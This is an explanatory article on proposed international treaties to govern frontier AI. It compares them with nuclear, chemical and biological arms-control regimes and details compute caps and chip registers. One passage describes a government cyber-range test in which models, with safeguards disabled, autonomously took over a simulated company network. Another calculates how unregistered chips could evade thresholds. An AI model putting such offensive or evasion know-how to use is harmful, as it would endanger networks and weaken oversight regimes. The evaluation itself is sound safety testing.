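# Treaties and international safety bodies for governing dual-use AI

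## Why a treaty is proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, a small number of companies make these models, mostly in the United States and China. The models can write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with nobody guiding them. Researchers, campaigners and a group of former world leaders have proposed that states govern this technology by treaty, much as they govern nuclear material. States would agree on limits to what anyone may build, and an international body would check that they comply, but no such treaty exists.

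Developers train a model by having computers work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's *weights* until its answers are good. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Most of the leading companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an *open-weight model*. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Regulators already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*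 (2025). Lawmakers are drawn to compute because it depends on expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas.

Frontier AI is a *dual-use technology*, meaning that it serves civilian purposes but can also serve military or other harmful ones. Older technologies pose the same problem. The chemistry used to make cheap fertiliser also supplied explosives in the First World War, and a civil reactor programme can hide a bomb programme. AI is an awkward case because the helpful act and the harmful one can be identical except for whose network they are carried out on.

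### The Zero Energy test

Britain provided a good example of this at the start of December 2026. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network the institute had built.

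The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company with valuable research. The institute spent five months on it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the designers did not plant a weak path for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model began on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network but no login. The institute told it only to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password.

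GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

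The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not have asked for the same attack. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no staff watching for intruders. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside, so they did not have to break into the outer machines first. A real company would also have cloud services, careless users and forgotten old computers, and it is hard to say whether these would help or hinder an intruder. The test therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that a model can find its own way through a small, carefully built network that nobody is watching. The institute considered this enough to endorse OpenAI's rating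 of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The same skill protects networks. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers tested several frontier models on a copy of their own research platform. For under £150, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The engineers fixed the problem, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed. An attacker's model would have worked in the same way but reported its findings to the attacker. Software makers benefit on a larger scale. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched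 more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

Attackers may still have the advantage for a while. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, one of Horne's senior colleagues, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But a law banning AI's cyber capabilities outright would take them from defenders too. Proposals for control therefore tend to address who may build such models, how powerful they may become and what checks they must pass.

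### What one country's law leaves open

The institute tested models from an American company. Britain could ban their sale at home, but it could not stop a criminal in a third country from using them, or similar models, to attack a British hospital. The case for an agreement between states starts with this problem. Scholefield and colleagues find three reasons in the literature for going beyond domestic rules. Harm from AI crosses borders, competition between states can lead each of them to neglect safety, and checking compliance will probably require help from several countries because AI hardware comes from a global supply chain.

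A country that restrains its own AI developers bears all the losses, including revenue, scientific progress and perhaps stronger defences. Every country shares the resulting safety, which is limited if the others carry on regardless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time a pause would gain. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks, could end in human extinction. The paper estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, with no limits on anyone else, would probably gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses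 from 2025, and the lead they depend on changes over time. If they are roughly right, a government that acted alone would be asking its industry for a large sacrifice to gain a matter of months. Companies face the same choice on a smaller scale. The paper notes that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would go on without him.

National rules are also hard to enforce across borders. Smugglers can move chips abroad, and engineers can take jobs in other countries and bring what they know with them. Model weights are even easier to move because they are files. Once a developer has published them, no authority can recall the copies, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safety filters. British officials already see some of the consequences. In late November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, which it had not yet seen at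 the beginning of the month. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made hacking software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a company's model (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers did not need frontier models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

Frontier abilities reach open-weight models before long. In AISI's tests, as reported by The Decoder, open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on separate cyber tasks and about seven months behind on a simulated network attack. In 2025 AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. If seven months also holds for Zero Energy, then by the middle of 2027 a model that anyone can download will be able to do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in November. However, the institute cautions that its figures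 do not predict whether open models will repeat the frontier's latest jumps. The spread of these abilities to open models is an argument against treaties as well as for them, because an agreement could govern only future models and would do nothing about weights already stored on thousands of hard disks.

### Treaties, promises and export controls

A *treaty* is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. It can have two parties or nearly two hundred, and it does not bind states that stay out. A state usually signs a treaty first and then ratifies it, which often requires a vote in its parliament. If the state later breaks the terms, it commits a legal wrong against the other parties. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model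 may be.

A *political commitment* is a public promise by governments that is not legally binding, such as a summit declaration or a code of conduct. If a government promises to test models before their release and then doesn't, other governments can complain and perhaps embarrass it, but they have no legal claim. The advantage is speed, since ministers can agree on a declaration without their parliaments and rewrite it when the technology changes.

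An *export control* is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. It does not require the agreement of the country it targets. The United States can refuse a licence for advanced chips without China's consent, but China has promised nothing and remains free to make its own chips, buy them elsewhere, or build whatever it likes with those it has. Export controls can also be combined with international agreements. Supplier states coordinate their control lists through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the precedents collected in *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), and a treaty can oblige its parties to keep export controls against outsiders, as MIRI's draft would.

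### The proposal and its rivals

The proposed arrangement has three parts. First, states agree by treaty on limits, such as a cap on the compute used to train any model or a requirement to pass safety tests before going further. Second, an international body trusted by the parties verifies compliance by tracking chips, inspecting the facilities that house them and testing models. Third, smaller countries, meaning here every country except the United States and China, join both as suppliers and as parties in their own right. They have their own interests to protect, and some make components essential to producing advanced chips, which they could withhold.

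The idea took its present form in 2023. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced systems, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. That November, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which AI safety institutes could order a pause in development. MIRI released a full draft treaty in November 2025, which Scher and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

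None of these texts comes from a government, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". The combination of all three parts is more a set of related proposals than a single plan, since the drafts differ on the role of smaller countries. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China begin alone and other countries join later, and a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two has the authority to change the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on an international network of AI safety institutes, and countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore already have such institutes.

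Many people who accept that frontier AI is dangerous still oppose a treaty. Some would rely instead on national regulation and its effects abroad. A firm that wants to sell in a large market often finds it simplest to follow that market's rules everywhere, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect" after the seat of the EU's institutions. The great advantage of this approach is that it requires no negotiation with rivals. However, it works only on developers who want customers in that market, which excludes military laboratories.

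Others want their own country to keep a lead. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless of diplomacy, so the more careful side should get there first and slow its opponents down in the meantime. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows how to align such systems with human values, so the winner would have something it could not control. A lead helps a great deal if the main danger is hostile governments and criminals with powerful tools, but if the danger is the systems themselves, it only gives the leader some extra time, which helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety.

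Others would welcome a treaty but doubt that one is achievable. Several of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review point to geopolitical rivalry, the differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and how slowly states negotiate and ratify agreements. They would rather strengthen existing summits, technical standards, declarations and safety institutes, and hope that binding agreements grow out of them. Maas and Villalobos, who are sympathetic to new institutions, give this view some support by observing that American policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the paper kept that sentence unchanged when it appeared again in July 2026. They still think the text is worth writing, because leaders who do become alarmed will need something they can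 negotiate over and adopt quickly.

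## How treaties govern nuclear, chemical and biological technology

States have tried for more than half a century to keep certain useful technologies from becoming weapons, and draft AI treaties borrow heavily from the agreements they made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses the nuclear treaty, the chemical treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports as models for a worldwide limit on compute. The agreement on biological weapons has no inspectors, and its history is mostly an example of what to avoid.

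### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards giving them up. All other parties promise never to acquire any. In return, they get a recognised right to civil nuclear technology, a promise of help from the countries that already have it, and some assurance that their neighbours are bound in the same way. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge having them.

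Because a civil programme can hide a military one, each party without nuclear weapons must also sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Safeguards* are the technical measures the IAEA uses to check independently that nobody is misusing a nuclear plant or diverting its material. The state declares its nuclear facilities, explains their design and sends regular accounts of the uranium and plutonium in each. The IAEA teaches inspectors to audit these accounts by examining the records, counting and identifying the items and taking their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

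To check for missing material, inspectors take what a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is there at the end. The remainder should be zero, apart from measurement errors. A large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of one per cent comes to 80 kg. The IAEA's unit of concern, the *significant quantity*, is roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The error could therefore hide the loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs, which is why the agency also needs its seals and cameras. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025).

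IAEA safeguards are fairly cheap. In 2014, according to the IAEA (2015), its staff carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, applied more than 23,000 seals and processed almost a million accounting entries. Safeguards cost 131 million euros from the agency's regular budget that year.

For its first decades, the system could easily miss undeclared activity because inspectors mostly checked what states chose to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, the agency introduced the *Additional Protocol* in 1997, a supplement that each state decides whether to accept. A state that accepts it must report on related research, manufacturing and trade as well as nuclear material. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places at short notice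 and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

Many states have still not accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2024 the IAEA had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force with 182 states, and 137 of these also had an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. The agency needs years of evidence to reach the broader conclusion, so the lack of one does not mean that a state was cheating.

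### Iran, from detection to the Security Council

Inspectors used the Additional Protocol successfully in Iran. In 2019 and 2020 they used it to visit three places that Iran had never declared, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA eventually concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, so the inspectors had found traces of work that stopped well over a decade before their visits.

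Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, and the dispute over the particles continued for years. A board of 35 states governs the agency and can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also reports that Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that deal on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against it. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

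The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and both have a veto. After a referral in 2006, by contrast, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal suspended those measures, and they returned in 2025. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, notes that two permanent members reject their return.

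So the inspectors can no longer account for the material that matters most, Iran's highly enriched uranium. When the attacks began in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% usual in weapons. That is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for almost a year and a half. Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the agency's board about this. In the latest quarter the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station. It does not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. It had planned its first visit there for the day the bombing started,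 according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran disputes that this is a breach. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that war had made safe access "materially impossible", and that treaty law lets a state suspend a duty it cannot perform. He pointed out that the agency had itself stopped work because of the danger. This is a reasonable defence for denying access during the weeks of bombing, and perhaps at the ruined plants. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not touch, most of which inspectors could not enter either. Najafi also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram". That is true, but under a safeguards agreement the board may act when inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted, and does not have to prove diversion. An AI treaty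 would need a similar rule, or a party could defeat it by refusing to admit inspectors.

Iran has at least stayed in the NPT, but North Korea did not. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It refused further access, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had caught North Korea early, but governments with far more power still could not agree on how to stop it.

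### Chemicals by list and by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, none of which may keep chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and amount suit that use. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, even though chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. This definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors cannot see intentions, so the Convention also includes three lists of chemicals to guide inspections.

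Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may have at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. The chemicals in Schedule 2 have some commercial uses but can easily be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War now used to make plastics. A country must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the OPCW may inspect those that make more than 200 tonnes. Inspectors check that the plant's work matches the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Companies can protect their trade secrets by negotiating what the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access.

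A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* at any site in that party's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms treaty, but as of 2025 no state had used it. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal secret intelligence, may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

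The OPCW's routine work has gone much better. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction under OPCW supervision of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that the parties had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. The OPCW's members then voted to let its own staff name those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could not veto either decision because the OPCW's members can decide by majority vote when they fail to agree.

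### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has nearly as many parties as the chemical treaty, but no inspectorate and very few staff. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or one of its allies may have a veto.

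The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly for political reasons. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, many officials thought such weapons had little military use, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its soil. The other reasons are biological. A culture in a small vial can grow into a large quantity within days, so inspectors would learn little from counting stocks. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can clean it before inspectors arrive. Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defence research and companies' secrets.

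The Soviet Union had already shown that a ban without inspections does little to stop a determined party. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet soon after signing it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people took part in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, but they learned its scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The accident and a few defectors exposed the programme, after almost two decades in which the treaty had given no one the right to inspect Soviet facilities.

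This lesson has limits, because nobody knows whether inspectors would have found Biopreparat, and the treaty did help make germ weapons disreputable. No government now admits to wanting them, but that disrepute did not stop the Soviet Union, which lied about its program.

### Clubs of suppliers

Countries that export sensitive goods also coordinate export controls through arrangements that are not treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Australia Group has done similar work for chemical and biological goods since 1985. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, including electronics and computers. Its 42 members include Russia but not China.

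Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods to control, but each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell one another about licences they have refused. A member may still approve a sale that another has recently refused, but it must report the approval within 60 days. Every change to the lists requires consensus, so any member can block it. This was tolerable while members broadly agreed, but adding items has been much harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have instead adopted matching controls of their own on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools. They could do so quickly because they had no treaty to amend, but the common lists now increasingly lag behind what the most important members control.

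Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have already had trouble controlling software exports. In 2013 they added "intrusion software", meaning certain hacking tools, to the control lists. Security researchers protested that the wording would also restrict the routine sharing of information about software flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017. The lists also exempt software in the public domain, and this exemption appears to cover most open-weight models.

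### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear regime is the first model for most proposals for governing AI, though critics have disputed the comparison since 2023.

Governments built the first bombs and reactors, whereas private companies control frontier AI. A treaty can still reach those companies, because it binds the state and the state passes laws that bind its firms. The chemical industry is also private, and it accepted inspections after helping to work out how they would run. Protecting commercial secrets is a bigger concern than private ownership. An inspector who sees too much of a chemical plant may learn one process, but someone who leaves an AI company with its model weights has the entire product. Fears about commercial secrets helped to defeat the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI companies have more to lose.

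A more serious difficulty is that AI has no separate weapon form. With uranium, inspectors can measure enrichment to help distinguish civilian from military use. The Bushehr reactor runs on fuel enriched to 4.5%, which is unusable in a bomb, while weapons use about 90%. The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because a country that has reached 20% has already done about nine tenths of the work of getting to weapons grade. No comparable measurement distinguishes an AI model that repairs networks from one that breaks into them. The chemical treaty's test of purpose would fit AI better as law, but inspectors would have little to measure.

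The same problem weakens the nuclear bargain as a model for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes offering countries access to advanced chips, much as the nuclear bargain offers access to reactors. A country could import the chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Almost everyone wants the chips, so the offer is a real inducement. However, a country that accepts a power station and its fuel still has to enrich the fuel further, or separate plutonium from it after use, before it can make a bomb. A data centre that runs a model for hospitals can run one for hackers the same day, so supplying chips would hand over more of the dangerous capability than supplying a reactor does.

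Critics also say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists are divided about future models, and expects testing to provide the evidence. The British institute's Zero Energy test has since provided much better evidence about hacking than anyone had in 2024. But it provides little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence, which is the danger MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent, so governments could easily agree about hacking and still disagree about loss of control.

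Belfield accepts that a finished AI model is intangible, since it is a file that inspectors can't weigh as they weigh uranium, but argues that its training is not. He notes that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. If the trend continued, a run in 2030 could be ten thousand times larger again. It would need tens of millions of H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI chip when he was writing, and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Hardly anyone could afford such a run, and nobody could easily hide it. AI also has fewer suppliers than nuclear technology. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Inspectors could therefore treat a training run much as they treat an enrichment plant.

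This convincingly answers the claim that there is nothing to inspect, but it depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of hardware in one place. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms cut the compute required, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Better algorithms are already a problem for any fixed compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want expert panels to revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which would mean lowering it and monitoring more and more computers. The IAEA does not have this problem, because new research does not halve the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

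The reply covers only the making of a model. Once a model exists, AI is more like biology, where one sample is enough to grow many more. Someone with a copy of the weights needs far less hardware to run the model than its developer needed to train it. Nuclear inspectors can follow a batch of uranium from the enrichment plant to the waste store, but AI inspectors could follow a model only until the first copy left its developer's control. A treaty on the nuclear pattern would therefore have to apply most of its controls before then.

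## What a treaty on frontier AI would forbid and allow

Draft treaties on AI mostly try to control how developers train models, but they differ over how much training to stop. The MIRI draft would forbid all large training runs from the start. Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow large runs until AI safety institutes judged one too risky. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without approved safety rules, but would not directly stop any training run.

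| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Size of a training run or a group of chips | Safety institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | A country lacks certified rules for frontier AI |
| Subject of the limit | Training, large groups of chips, research into better AI | Further development of that model | Imports of the most advanced AI chips |
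| Decision-maker | The United States and China | AI safety institutes | An international agency and the exporting countries |
| Still allowed | Running existing models, small training runs, AI for specific tasks | Any model that satisfies its auditors | Training of any size that meets the certified rules |

### Limits on training runs

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence, which it defines as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the working rules limit the compute used in training. Any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's reasons. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge intentions, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a weapon depends on intent.

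A training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. The article itself and MIRI's summary of May 2026 both include the approval requirement for the middle band, although Scher and colleagues still describe that band in their commentary as requiring "reporting but not approval".

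A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of a finished model. It targets the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so no treaty could stop people from running them, but this limit would prohibit large changes to them.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained with less compute, using 2025 methods, to be harmless, and they wanted some margin for error. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used three times as much to train its V3 model. As a precedent for setting a ceiling below what already exists, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United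 States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They present all their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil, set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. It also banned possessing or using any model above the ceiling, which would have outlawed GPT-4, a model already on sale at the time.

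The ceiling is far below the compute used in current frontier runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger, though companies seldom publish the figures. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than ten times the ceiling by 2025. GPT-4, the first of them, used about 20 times the ceiling, so the draft would forbid training it again by its original methods.

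### The chip register

Developers could evade these limits by training models on hidden chips, so the draft requires countries to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a facility open to inspection. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second.

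Each country has 120 days to find its groups of chips and submit a list of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller group may have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. The rule would affect few private individuals, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

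A simple formula connects the chip limit to the training limits:

training time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15, useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years.

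Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheat. They assume that the chips use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which makes the arithmetic less precise but twice as fast, and that they run at 50% utilisation. The two runs then take 7.3 days and two years. So a group with 16 unregistered chips could secretly pass the reporting threshold within weeks, as the drafters accept, but would need years to reach the forbidden one.

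The post-training limit is less well protected. By the same formula, 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. A patient group could retrain an open-weight model beyond the legal limit without owning enough chips to register. It would struggle with the largest open models, because their weights alone take up about a terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026) and 16 H100s have little more memory than that.

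A large data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors could use a register to locate it, but they would also have to know at all times what its chips were doing.

The draft also lets the governing council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. Without a cap, a country could legally stockpile chips, leave the agreement and train a forbidden model before anyone could respond.

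### Limits on research

Under a cap on compute, models would still improve through better data and algorithms, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and Barnett cites estimates as extreme as a sixtieth. At the slower rate, it would take a little under six years before a run at the ceiling could produce a model as capable as one from today's largest known run, and at the faster rate about 18 months.

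The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body sorts this work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. The ban is meant to cover all these activities because a company in one country could otherwise hire a researcher in a second to run experiments on chips in a third, and each government could claim that the research was happening somewhere else.

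These controls on civilian science would be unusually strict. The drafters' main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI research is already spread across private companies, but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it, which is few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

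The boundary between permitted and banned research would be hard to draw. Research on specific applications would stay legal, but a more efficient way to train a medical model may well work for any model. The rules would also constrain researchers trying to make superintelligence safe, who are supposed to benefit most from a halt. They would have only old models and small new ones to study, unless the technical body granted them an exception.

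### What the MIRI draft leaves alone

Hospitals, programmers, network defenders and other users could keep using existing AI models, and companies could still sell access to them, including ChatGPT in its present form. Developers could also build AI for particular tasks such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests even from the 10^24 ceiling, if neither the United States nor China objected. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Member countries could normally sell the chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

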